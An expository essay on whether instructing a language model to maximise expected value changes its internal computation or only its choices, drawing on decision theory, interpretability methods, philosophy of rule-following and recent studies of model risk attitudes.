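# Does telling a language model to maximise expected value change how it decides?

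## Expected value, gambles and the inside of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. People use these models to make or recommend decisions with uncertain outcomes, and they can include an instruction in the prompt about how to decide, such as "maximise expected value". The expected value (EV) of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. It is an open question whether this instruction changes how a model decides or only how it describes its decision.

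Suppose someone offers a model a choice between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, with nothing if the gamble fails. They make the same offer in two separate conversations, but in the second they add "maximise expected value", an EV instruction. The sure option has an EV of 1 × 40 = 40 and the gamble has an EV of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so a model following the instruction should take the gamble. If the model takes the $40 in the first conversation and the gamble in the second, that doesn't show that it calculated the two EVs and picked the larger one.

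But a model that had become more inclined to gamble would do the same. A second pair helps to tell these apart by offering $40 for certain or a 30% chance of $100, which has an EV of only $30. A model that maximises EV takes the gamble in the first pair and the $40 in the second, while a model that is only more inclined to gamble may well take both gambles. Even two correct choices don't show what the instruction changed. It might alter the wording of the answer, the model's general tendency to gamble, the weight it gives to quantities it already works out, or the calculation itself.

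### Why a sensible chooser can refuse the better bet

Refusing the first gamble needn't be a mistake. Decision theorists usually separate the amount of money an outcome brings from its utility, a number for how much the chooser values that outcome. If an option pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and u is the chooser's utility function, then

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

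A risk-neutral chooser cares only about the EV of a gamble, and so is indifferent between $50 for certain and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. Their utility function u is a straight line. A risk-averse chooser prefers the certain $50. Expected utility theory accounts for this with a concave u, which means each extra dollar adds less utility than the last.

A chooser with the concave utility function u(x) = √x gets a utility of about 6.3 from the sure $40. The 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as a sure $25, so the chooser takes the $40 even though the gamble has a higher EV. The chooser also turns down the 30% gamble, which has an expected utility of 3. An EV instruction amounts to telling this chooser to treat u as linear, which would make it take the 50% gamble but still turn down the 30% one.

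The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* retells an example Bernoulli gave in 1738. A lottery ticket has a 50% chance of winning 20,000 ducats, so its EV is 10,000 ducats whoever holds it. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket and a pauper can't, because they differ in how much the money matters to them.

Strictly, utility applies to a person's total wealth, not to the winnings alone, which makes the square-root explanation less convincing for small sums. If the square-root chooser has $10,000 in the bank, the sure $40 yields √10,040, about 100.20, while the gamble averages √10,100 and √10,000, about 100.25, so the chooser now gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the companion entry on rival theories, gives a more general result by Matthew Rabin.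 An expected-utility maximiser who would refuse, at any level of wealth, a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum at all. Almost nobody is that cautious, so a concave u probably doesn't fully explain why people turn down small bets.

One alternative in the same entry, risk-weighted expected utility, leaves the value of money unchanged but changes how much the better outcomes count. It replaces the probability p with a function r(p). If u is a straight line and r(p) = p², a 50% chance of $100 is worth 0.25 × 100 = $25, the same as it was worth to the square-root chooser. Both rules value any gamble with a single prize and nothing otherwise at p² times the prize. Choices between such gambles and sure sums therefore can't show whether a person or a language model cares less about extra dollars or discounts uncertain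 gains.

Language models tend to be cautious when nobody tells them how to choose. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models menus of investments, such as an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% against an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. They estimated that all twelve models were risk averse, so an instruction to maximise expected value could change their choices. The study is weaker evidence about how models calculate expected value, because each menu states the expected return and the model never has to multiply a probability by a payoff.

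The questions in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) do require the multiplication. One offers 3,500 for certain or an 80% chance of 5,000, which has an EV of 4,000. The paper compares each model with an imaginary risk-neutral chooser called *economicus*, and some models already choose almost exactly as *economicus* would. An EV instruction could change those models' choices very little, whatever it changes inside them. Neither study's standard prompt contains an EV instruction, so both show how models choose before one is added.

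### From the prompt to the choice

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

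Each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from other tokens, which is how the "50%" and the "$100" can come to bear on each other. A feed-forward network then transforms the hidden state at each token separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as a sum:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

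Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Early information can therefore last until the final layer, and later layers can build on what earlier ones added.

In the usual design, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. The model predicts its next word from that state. The position of the instruction therefore matters too. If "maximise expected value" comes after the two options, the hidden states at the options' tokens are the same with or without it, and any effect must arise at later tokens.

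At the end of the stack the model converts the last hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i (not a utility in the earlier sense) and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose the prompt labels the sure $40 "A" and the gamble "B", and B's logit is 1 higher than A's. The model picks B over A about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% at 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

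The letter a model prints is therefore a fairly crude measurement. An instruction that moves B from slightly behind A to slightly ahead flips the choice at low temperature, even though little has changed inside the model. An instruction that widens B's lead from 1 to 3 may not change the choice. Buchanan and Foster found something similar when they added an irrelevant third option to a menu. The models' ranking of the original two options stayed fairly stable, but the strength of the preference changed, and this showed in their choices only when the two options were nearly tied.

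All of this describes a model that answers at once, with a single letter. Models can also write out their reasoning first. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that has written "0.5 × 100 = 50" can read the product from its own text. A model that must answer immediately has to compute whatever it needs in one pass through a fixed number of layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalises this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written reasoning. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text.

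Writing out reasoning makes a large difference in practice. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning, and less to what models can do in a single pass. One multiplication is a short computation, so the limit on depth doesn't rule out a model calculating an expected value without writing out the steps. But because of that limit, evidence about models that reason in writing before they answer doesn't automatically apply to models that answer immediately.

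The wording of a prompt determines which case an experiment tests. In one condition, Ge and colleagues ask for only "A" or "B". In two others, they ask for the letter plus either a brief sentence or a brief mathematical explanation. If the model prints the letter first, the explanation comes too late to influence the choice. The paper doesn't separate explanations given before the choice from those given after it. Reasoning models complicate this further because they usually write at length before replying.

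### Four tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some quantity from hidden states. To look for EV, they could run a language model on a few hundred gambles, save the hidden state at the last token of each, and fit one weight per number in the state so that the weighted sum comes close to the gamble's EV. If the probe also works on gambles it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain EV in a form that a simple formula can extract. The result can depend heavily on which quantity the probe is trained to predict. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. Similarly, a network might represent the difference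 between two EVs without representing either one in a form the probe can find.

A successful probe shows that a model represents a quantity. It doesn't show that the model uses the quantity, which would mean that altering it changes the model's choice in the predicted way. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that probes of Qwen3 14B often recovered which category a word belonged to, but the directions the probes identified had only weak control over the model's predictions. A probe can also succeed by memorising particular words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers test for this by giving words random labels and checking whether the probe learns those just as well.

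Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the same place in the other, and let the computation continue. With the $40 example, they could take a hidden state from the run with the EV instruction, insert it into the run without, and measure how far the gamble's logit rises relative to the sure option's. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle" until a model no longer completed a sentence with "Seattle", then restored the original hidden states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Early feed-forward layers at the landmark's name and later attention at the final token both mattered. Patching can show that a particular place in the network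 carries something the output depends on, but it can't by itself identify what, because a whole hidden state carries many things at once and mixing mismatched states from two runs can produce effects of its own.

Steering also changes hidden states, but by adding a direction to them. A common recipe is to average the hidden states over prompts that show some behaviour, subtract the average over prompts that don't, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

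steered state = hidden state + α × (average with − average without)

The number α sets the steering strength. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents steering as a way to check whether a feature influences the output or merely accompanies it. If adding a "risk" direction makes a model take more gambles, that direction can affect its choices, but the model may not rely on it without steering. The difference between prompts with and without an EV instruction would also include any other differences between them, such as economic vocabulary, and steering with it could change the tone of an answer as well as the choice, or only the tone.

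Researchers using probes or the usual steering recipe must decide in advance what to look for. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes that a sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, doesn't require this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild each hidden state from a small number of active features chosen from a very large set. The set is typically 16 to 128 times as wide as the hidden state, according to Zhang and colleagues, so a hidden state of 4,096 numbers would get about 65,000 to 524,000 features. People then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The best-known example is a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up made the model write about the bridge.

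A sparse autoencoder could find a feature that activates when a prompt mentions expected value. Any name for the feature would be an interpretation, because it might track the phrase, the subject of gambling or an actual quantity. Researchers would have to vary the payoffs and intervene on the feature to find out which. The autoencoder also reconstructs the network's activations imperfectly, so its features may miss a calculation the network performs. All four tools need access to hidden states. Outside researchers have that access for models with public weights, but generally not for the leading commercial models.

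## What the instruction asks for and what obeying it could consist of

Researchers bring expected value (EV) into prompts in at least four ways, which papers don't always distinguish. A prompt can state the objective of maximising EV, supply or request the EV figure, name the action with the highest EV, or tell the model only to maximise its reward. For a choice between $40 and a 50% chance of $100, these prompts differ greatly in how much the model must work out for itself.

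| What the prompt does | Example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| States the objective | "Choose the option with the highest expected value." | Calculate both EVs, compare them and pick the larger |
| Supplies the EV figure | "The gamble has an expected value of $50." | Decide whether EV matters, then compare $50 with $40 |
| Requests the EV figure | "First calculate the gamble's expected value." | Calculate it, then decide whether it matters |
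| Names the best action | "The gamble has the highest expected value." | Decide whether to go along with this |
| Mentions only reward | "Maximise your reward." | Decide what counts as reward and how to treat uncertainty, then do everything else |

Strictly, a prompt is an expected value (EV) instruction only if it states the objective, and even then the rest of the prompt can supply most of the calculation. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a collection of rubrics and test items, includes an item that states the goal "Maximise expected value" and offers $100 for certain or a 50% chance of $201. The correct answer is the gamble. In a second version the prize is $199, and the correct answer is the sure $100. But both items print the gamble's EV beside it, so the model only has to compare that figure with $100. Another item offers $10 or a lottery ticket with a face value of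 $10 and a payout ratio of about 90%, so the model has to work out that the ticket's EV is about $9.

A model can be asked to calculate expected value (EV) without being told to maximise it. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the St. Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every tails. In one prompt, they asked the model to calculate the game's EV and then name the most it would pay to play. The EV is infinite, yet 23 of 28 models named a finite price. Those answers were consistent with the prompt, which didn't tell the models to pay up to the EV.

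*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its slot-machine prompts as an explicit instruction to maximise expected value. According to the appendix, the prompt states that the game has a negative expected value and that stopping at once maximises expected value, so a model that stops may simply be following that advice. Another prompt says "Maximize your reward", which a model could read as a reason to go for the biggest prize. Under that reading, it should choose a 30% chance of $100 over a sure $40, although the sure $40 has the higher expected value.

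### What "value" leaves open

A prompt that states the objective still leaves "value" open to interpretation. The simplest reading is money, and one item in the propensity battery specifies the highest "expected payment". The meaning is less clear when the reward is points or tokens. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offers the model 5 tokens for certain or a 50% chance of 20, and asks it to assess which option is better for itself. The prompt states no objective and doesn't mention anything the tokens could buy, so a model that takes the 5 tokens hasn't made a mistake. Adding "maximise expected value" would make the gamble the correct choice, since it yields 10 tokens on average, but only if value means the number of tokens.

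If "value" means utility, the instruction may change nothing. A chooser with the square-root utility function already maximises expected utility by taking the sure $40, so it could obey the instruction without changing its choice.

A model could also take "value" to mean how good an outcome would feel, and its answer might then depend on how it estimates those feelings. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how happy they would be to win or lose various sums, and fitted curves in which the rating grows with the sum raised to some power. When two of the models, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, rated each sum in a separate prompt, the power was about 0.2. When they rated all the sums together, it was 0.96 or higher for gains. With a power of 0.2, winning $100 feels only 1.2 times as good as winning $40, so a 50% chance of $100 has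 a lower expected value than a sure $40. With a power of 0.97, it feels 2.4 times as good, so the gamble has the higher expected value. This only illustrates the ambiguity, because the models' ratings mostly didn't predict their choices better than the sums of money did.

The number of plays matters too. Suppose a bet wins half the time and pays three times the stake, so each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average. Someone with $100 and ten rounds to play maximises the expected final balance by staking everything every time. That balance is about $5,767, but the chance of having anything left is 1 in 1,024. A model that refuses to bet this way may be bad at following the instruction, or it may have assumed the user wants a good result in a typical run. Lee and colleagues' slot machine avoids this ambiguity because every bet loses 10% on average, so stopping maximises the expected balance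 however long the game is.

Finally, the instruction doesn't determine which option to choose when EVs are equal. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave OpenAI models a choice of three actions with the same EV. The written solution correctly showed that all three were equal, then called the risk-free option "a natural tie-breaker", and the models chose it every time. Most of the models Marks and Vollberg tested also usually took a sure sum over a gamble with the same EV. A model can therefore follow the EV rule perfectly and still prefer safer options. Choices between options with equal EVs are a good test for this preference, but they can't show that a model has broken the rule.

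### Four possible effects in one equation

It is tempting to ask whether the instruction alters the model's computation, but the answer is trivially yes. Later tokens attend to the instruction, so their hidden states change. Adding "please" or a comment about the weather would change them too. The useful question is what kind of change the instruction makes, and a simple model of choice helps to separate the possibilities:

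log-odds of gambling = b₀ + b₁(EV difference) + b₂(probability) + b₃(payoff)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of gambling to the chance of taking the sure option. The EV difference is the gamble's EV minus the sure amount, the probability is the chance of winning, and the payoff is the size of the prize. Researchers estimate each coefficient b from many choices.

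This equation fits language models naturally. When a model answers with a single letter, the log-odds equal the difference between the two letters' logits divided by the temperature, because the rest of the softmax formula cancels. Buchanan and Foster show that choosing a letter this way is mathematically the same as a standard economic model in which each option has a fixed score plus random noise, and the temperature sets the amount of noise. The assumption that the logit difference is a weighted sum of EV, probability and payoff is a further simplification and could be wrong.

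A *change of wording* leaves all four coefficients where they were. A *change of threshold* moves only b₀, so the model shifts towards or away from gambles by the same amount whatever the numbers are. A *change of weights* moves b₁, b₂ or b₃. For example, the EV difference might count for more and the size of the prize for less. A *new computation* should change b₁ from zero to a nonzero value, because the model now calculates a product it didn't calculate before.

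An instruction could also make a model less random. It can't change the temperature setting, but it can spread the logits further apart, which multiplies every coefficient by the same number. The percentages below illustrate how this differs from the other effects, for a model that starts with b₀ = −1 and b₁ = 0.05 per dollar and responds to probability and payoff only through the EV. They are how often the model would gamble when the alternative is a sure $40.

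| Effect of the instruction | b₀ | b₁ | 50% chance of $100 | 30% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or wording only | −1 | 0.05 | 38% | 18% |
| Change of threshold | +1 | 0.05 | 82% | 62% |
| Change of weights | −1 | 0.20 | 73% | 5% |
| Less randomness | −2 | 0.10 | 27% | 5% |

Less randomness makes this model worse at following the instruction on the first gamble, because it now chooses the sure $40, which it already preferred, even more often. Doubling both coefficients also leaves the point of indifference unchanged. The model still gambles half the time when the gamble's EV is $20 higher than the sure amount. Changing the weights reduces that difference to $5, compared with $0 for a model that maximised EV.

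The two example pairs can rule out some crude rules. A model that always takes the safer option takes the $40 twice, and a model that always takes the larger prize gambles twice. A model that follows the EV rule takes the 50% gamble and refuses the 30% one, but so does a model that gambles whenever it has at least an even chance of winning. Because the prize and the sure amount are the same in both pairs, the EV difference changes only when the probability does. A third pair, $40 or a 50% chance of $60, separates the two rules. The gamble's EV is only $30, so a model following the EV rule takes the $40, while one following the even-chance rule gambles. Estimating b₁ requires many such pairs, in which the probability, the prize and the sure amount vary independently.

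### Why choices can't reveal a new computation

Even with better pairs, the same result can have more than one explanation. Suppose researchers run a large, well-designed set of gambles and find that an EV instruction raises b₁ from 0 to 0.2. The model may always have multiplied the probability by the payoff somewhere in its layers, with the product having no influence on the choice until the instruction arrived, which would be a change of weights. Or it may not have multiplied them at all until the instruction made it do so, which would be a new computation.

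Both explanations predict the same choices on every possible gamble, with and without the instruction. The coefficient b₁ measures how much the product affects the choice, so it is zero whether the product is missing or ignored. Collecting more choices makes the estimate of b₁ more precise but doesn't help to determine which explanation is correct.

A model that already chooses by EV isn't a clean case either. For a single prize p × x against a sure sum s, the gamble has the higher EV exactly when

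ln p + ln x > ln s

With the first example pair, ln 0.5 + ln 100 is about 3.91 and ln 40 is about 3.69, so the model should gamble. With a 30% chance, the sum falls to 3.40 and the model should take the $40. A network could add and compare these logarithms without representing the expected values of $50 or $30. It would choose like a perfect EV maximiser on every gamble of this form, and one couldn't tell from b₁ alone that it hadn't multiplied probability by payoff.

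### A standard for choices or a way of choosing

Whether such a network has obeyed the instruction depends partly on what the instruction requires. Moral philosophers have argued about a similar question. Act utilitarianism holds that an act is right if it does at least as much good as any alternative. Critics objected that nobody can live by this, because a drowning man would die while a bystander worked out the consequences of saving him. Calculating is also an act, so a consistent utilitarian would have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end.

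In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) replied that these critics had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The Polish version, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (Bales, 1973), gives the extreme example of a principle that an act is right if and only if it has the property of rightness, which is true of all right acts but no use to someone deciding what to do. A theory can therefore be correct about which acts are right even if trying to apply it by calculation is impractical or self-defeating. Bales was arguing only that these critics' arguments don't refute act utilitarianism, not that it is true.

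Later philosophers have built on the distinction between criterion and decision procedure. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure that relies mainly on rules. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, associates the distinction with Hare and Railton.

"Choose the option with the highest expected value" is, on its face, a criterion that identifies the correct choice without requiring any calculation. A model with shaky arithmetic might meet it more often by using a good rule of thumb than by calculating. Huang and colleagues instead ask the model to calculate the EV first, which is a step in a procedure and gives no criterion for choosing. On the most literal reading, a user who gives an EV instruction and gets the right choices has got what they asked for, but those choices don't show that the model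 adopted the procedure.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, draws a related distinction between rules that fit behaviour and rules that guide it. For Quine, a rule fits behaviour if it describes it correctly, and guides behaviour if it helps cause it. A falling stone fits the law of falling bodies, but nobody thinks the law guides it. Quine also imagines Danish schoolboys, half of whom learn English from one grammar and half from another. The two sets of rules look different but allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all end up speaking alike. Both grammars therefore fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it.

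Multiplying a prize by its probability and adding their logarithms always rank single-prize gambles the same way. If a model's choices on these gambles fit one rule, they also fit the other, so we can't tell from the choices which rule, if either, guides the model. Ge and colleagues measure this kind of fit when they compare models with the risk-neutral *economicus*. A model can score well whether it multiplies, adds logarithms or uses many learned shortcuts.

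Quine thought people were guided by a rule only if they knew it and could state it. He was suspicious of anything between this and behaviour that merely fits a rule, and his target was Noam Chomsky's view that speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state. Quine argued that this view means something only if following such rules shows up in other dispositions besides which sentences a speaker accepts. He thought asking speakers which grammar they use doesn't help, because nobody has yet explained what the question means. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King describes a general consensus that Chomsky answered these criticisms, but argues that he didn't.

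Quine's test needs some care with language models, because a model with an EV instruction in its prompt can state the rule by repeating it. That satisfies one of Quine's conditions without showing that the rule caused the choice. But researchers can change a network's hidden state, which Quine couldn't do with a schoolboy, and see whether the choice moves as one rule or the other predicts. This gives the idea of an unspoken rule a much clearer meaning, because "the model multiplies" and "the model adds logarithms" predict different things inside the network even when they predict the same answers.

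### Three levels of description

Economists often don't address whether expected utility should guide decisions. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended it as a description of how people behave, but denied that people calculate it. They compared people to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls. On this "as-if" view, a utility function summarises a person's choices.

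Marks and Vollberg's study shows that the summary can differ from the simplest account of a chooser. Five of their nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher EV and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower EV. Prospect theory, which adds curved values and extra weight on losses, still described most models' choices best, partly because it also captured their preference for the sure option in ties. This doesn't show that the models were working through the equations of prospect theory. Buchanan and Foster go further than most as-if accounts by reading some models' logits directly instead of inferring utilities from choices. But logits are the output of the computation, so reading them doesn't show how the model produced them. They also trained a model to match chosen levels of risk aversion very closely, which shows that training can make a model fit a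 utility function but not how the model does so.

*Vision*, a 1982 book by the neuroscientist David Marr, offers a useful way to organise all this. It separates three levels: what a system computes and why (the computational level), the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level), and the physical machinery that carries them out. A cash register and a person with a pencil both add, but they may represent numbers differently, follow different steps and share no parts.

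At the computational level, an EV instruction changes how a model decides if it changes the function from probabilities and payoffs to choices. A change of threshold or weights does this, and good behavioural tests can detect both, but a change of wording does not. The differences between multiplying and adding logarithms, and between ignoring a product and never calculating it, are algorithmic. At the lowest level, some activations always change, so the question about altered computation was trivial. People who disagree about whether a model "really" maximises EV may be thinking of different levels.

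### Is choosing correctly enough?

There is a reasonable case that maximising expected value (EV) just means choosing in accordance with it. Someone who asks a model to maximise EV usually wants the option with the highest EV and doesn't much care how the model finds it. A calculator that works in binary is still multiplying. If a model picks the right option on every gamble, in every format and at every stake, it's hard to see what the user is missing.

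But nobody tests a model on every gamble. Suppose a model has chosen perfectly on thousands of single-prize gambles and is then offered either $40 for certain or a gamble that pays $70 with 50% probability and $20 otherwise. The gamble's EV is $35 + $10 = $45, so the model should take it. A model that adds the logarithms of the top prize and its probability will value the gamble at only $35 and take the $40. This model and one that calculates the full EV would both have passed the earlier tests, so the user would discover the problem only when the model started to lose money.

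Huang and colleagues found that most models, like people, offered modest sums for the original St. Petersburg game. The resemblance ended when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses and most models bid exactly its EV of $21. Ge and colleagues, by contrast, provide some evidence of consistent choices. Reasoning models in their study behaved similarly when the researchers reordered the options, described them as gains or losses, or replaced stated probabilities with a history of outcomes. Conversational models were much more sensitive to these changes. Good choices across varied presentations are stronger evidence of a stable rule than good choices on one kind of question, though they still don't identify the steps behind it.

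A defender of the behavioural view can accept all this and ask for a wider range of tests. That reply works for the model that fails on two-prize gambles, which wasn't maximising EV even by the behavioural standard. Testing more gambles would have shown this. Easy items are especially unhelpful. According to the rubric in the propensity battery, a mildly risk-seeking chooser can still solve some of the battery's EV problems, so a correct answer may show very little.

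Knowing which procedure a model uses would help to decide which new cases to worry about. A model that multiplies might make mistakes with awkward numbers, such as a 37% chance of $683, while one that relies on rough comparisons might make mistakes whenever two expected values are close, even if the numbers are round. A high score on ordinary gambles doesn't show which mistakes to expect. More testing of this kind also can't distinguish a change of weights from a new computation. Interchange tests, a form of activation patching that swaps hidden states between gambles, are one way to tell them apart.

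## What the instruction does to a model's choices

Telling a model to maximise expected value (EV) can only correct choices that don't already maximise it, so the effect depends on how the model chooses without the instruction. Huang and colleagues come fairly close to testing this instruction. They ask models for a game's EV before the models name a price, but don't tell them to maximise it. Other researchers have tried to change models' attitudes to risk by asking for caution or boldness, showing examples, or training the models further.

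### How closely models already follow expected value

Marks and Vollberg asked nine models to choose between a sure amount and a coin flip, with sums from £0.20 to £12. The table shows how often eight of them took the coin flip. The first row covers Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano.

| Model | Gamble has the higher EV | Gamble has the lower EV |
|---|---|---|
| Five closest to EV | 94.3–99.9% | 0.2–10.0% |
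| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

The ninth model, GPT-4o-mini, took the gamble 54% of the time when the gamble had the lower EV and 57% of the time when the two EVs were equal.

If a model already takes 99.9% of the good gambles and almost none of the bad ones, it makes almost no mistakes that an instruction to maximise expected value could correct, though the instruction may still change its logits or its choices when options tie.

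Llama 4 Maverick has much more room to improve. Suppose the instruction changed only its threshold, adding 1 to the log-odds of gambling in every case. The rate at which it takes good gambles would rise from 32% to about 56%, and the rate for bad gambles from 23% to about 45%. With equal numbers of each, its share of correct choices would rise only from about 55% to 56%. This estimate is rough because it treats all good gambles as equally attractive, and likewise all bad ones. An experimenter who offered only good gambles would see the rise from 32% to 56% and might well conclude that the instruction had worked.

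Even the best scores in the table don't show that a model can use probabilities, because every gamble was a coin flip. A model can compare a coin flip for £8 or nothing with a sure £3 by halving the prize and subtracting the sure amount, so these choices can't distinguish a model that weighs expected value from one that weighs only sums of money. A model that scores well on these gambles might do much worse with a 37% chance of winning.

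### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues did vary the probabilities. They tested 20 systems, six of which were intermediate training versions of other models, and found that the systems fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems, mostly chose like the risk-neutral *economicus*. Conversational models behaved much less like it.

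The researchers correlated how often a model picks an option across all the questions with how often *economicus* does. A score of 1 means the two patterns match perfectly. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.86 and 1, while GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other leading conversational models scored below 0.5. People scored only 0.14, probably because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from EV. The split also appears within model families. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct belongs to the conversational group and the mathematical version of the model to the reasoning group, which suggests that mathematical training accounts for much of the difference.

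An EV instruction therefore has more to correct in a conversational model. But a high score is weaker evidence of calculating EV than it appears to be, because all 324 questions for each model come from three pairs of gambles.

| Option A | Option B | EV of A | EV of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
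| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

A model could get all three right without calculating expected values, by taking the larger prize unless the smaller one is at least twice as likely. For losses, which the study also includes, the model would reverse the answer. This rule fails on many other gambles. Given a choice between a 30% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $90, a model following it would choose the first, which has an expected value of $30, over the second, which has an expected value of $45.

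Ge and colleagues also fitted a formula to each model's choices, with a curve for the value of money, a curve for probability and a number for decisiveness. The formula multiplies the difference between the options by the decisiveness number, then converts the result into a choice rate. For gains with stated probabilities, the curves were similar for reasoning and conversational models, apart from GPT-4.1's. Decisiveness was above 800 for the leading reasoning models and between 27 and 221 for the conversational ones.

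That looks more like a difference in randomness than in how heavily the models weigh probability and payoff. An EV instruction might make a conversational model choose more like a reasoning model just by spreading its logits further apart. But the estimates are shaky, because three pairs of gambles are very few for a formula with four parameters, and Ge and colleagues warn against reading the values precisely. Conversational models also change their answers when the options swap places, and spreading the logits would make that worse.

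In this study, asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to *economicus*, but asking for a brief mathematical explanation often moved them away again. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. The effect of the mathematical prompt counts against the idea that an EV instruction works simply by making the answer more mathematical. However, that prompt doesn't specify what to calculate, so asking for EV in particular could still work better.

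Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, reported a less favourable result for reasoning models. They fitted a range of utility functions to the choices of six small open models between randomly generated lotteries. The best function predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a conversational model, but only 74% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 60% for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. By contrast, the formula in the other study fits Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost perfectly when the question states the probabilities.

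The gambles may explain this, since three pairs are much easier to fit than thousands of lotteries. Answer length may matter too. Wang and colleagues cut each answer off after 50 tokens, which left their reasoning models very little room to work anything out in writing, while Ge and colleagues allowed 1,024. If so, an EV instruction might have a much larger effect on a model that has space to calculate.

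### Risk attitudes in the logits

Buchanan and Foster measured risk attitudes more finely. They read the logits of the answer letters in seven open-weight models, and estimated the preferences of five commercial models from repeated answers. They then described each model's preferences with a formula:

value = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

Here μ is an investment's expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation and β is the penalty for risk. A model that maximised expected return would have a β of zero. The estimates of β range from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to about 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B.

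Suppose a model must choose between an investment with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another with an expected return of 16% and a standard deviation of 40%. With Qwen's β, the formula gives them values of about 6.9 and 10.3, so it predicts that Qwen will choose the riskier investment, which also has the higher EV. With Ministral's β, the values are about −1.4 and −5.2, so it predicts that Ministral will choose the safer one. Although both models are risk averse, an instruction to maximise EV should therefore change only Ministral's choice in this case.

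A second number, κ, measures how strongly the logits respond to a difference in value. It is about 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B. Estimating β and κ with and without an EV instruction could show whether the instruction makes choices less random, which would raise κ and leave β unchanged, or reduces the weight on risk, which would lower β. A change of threshold is harder to identify. In the menus used for these estimates, the investment with the higher return was always the riskier one too, so a general lean towards risk could look like a lower β.

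Buchanan and Foster also tested two reworded prompts, neither of which mentioned expected value as a goal. Presenting the same menus as a compact table cut the β of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is almost risk neutral. Using neutral synonyms cut it to 0.0058. The other models changed less, but if β falls after someone adds "maximise expected value" to a prompt, the meaning of those words may not be the cause. A fair test needs control prompts that change the wording without changing the objective.

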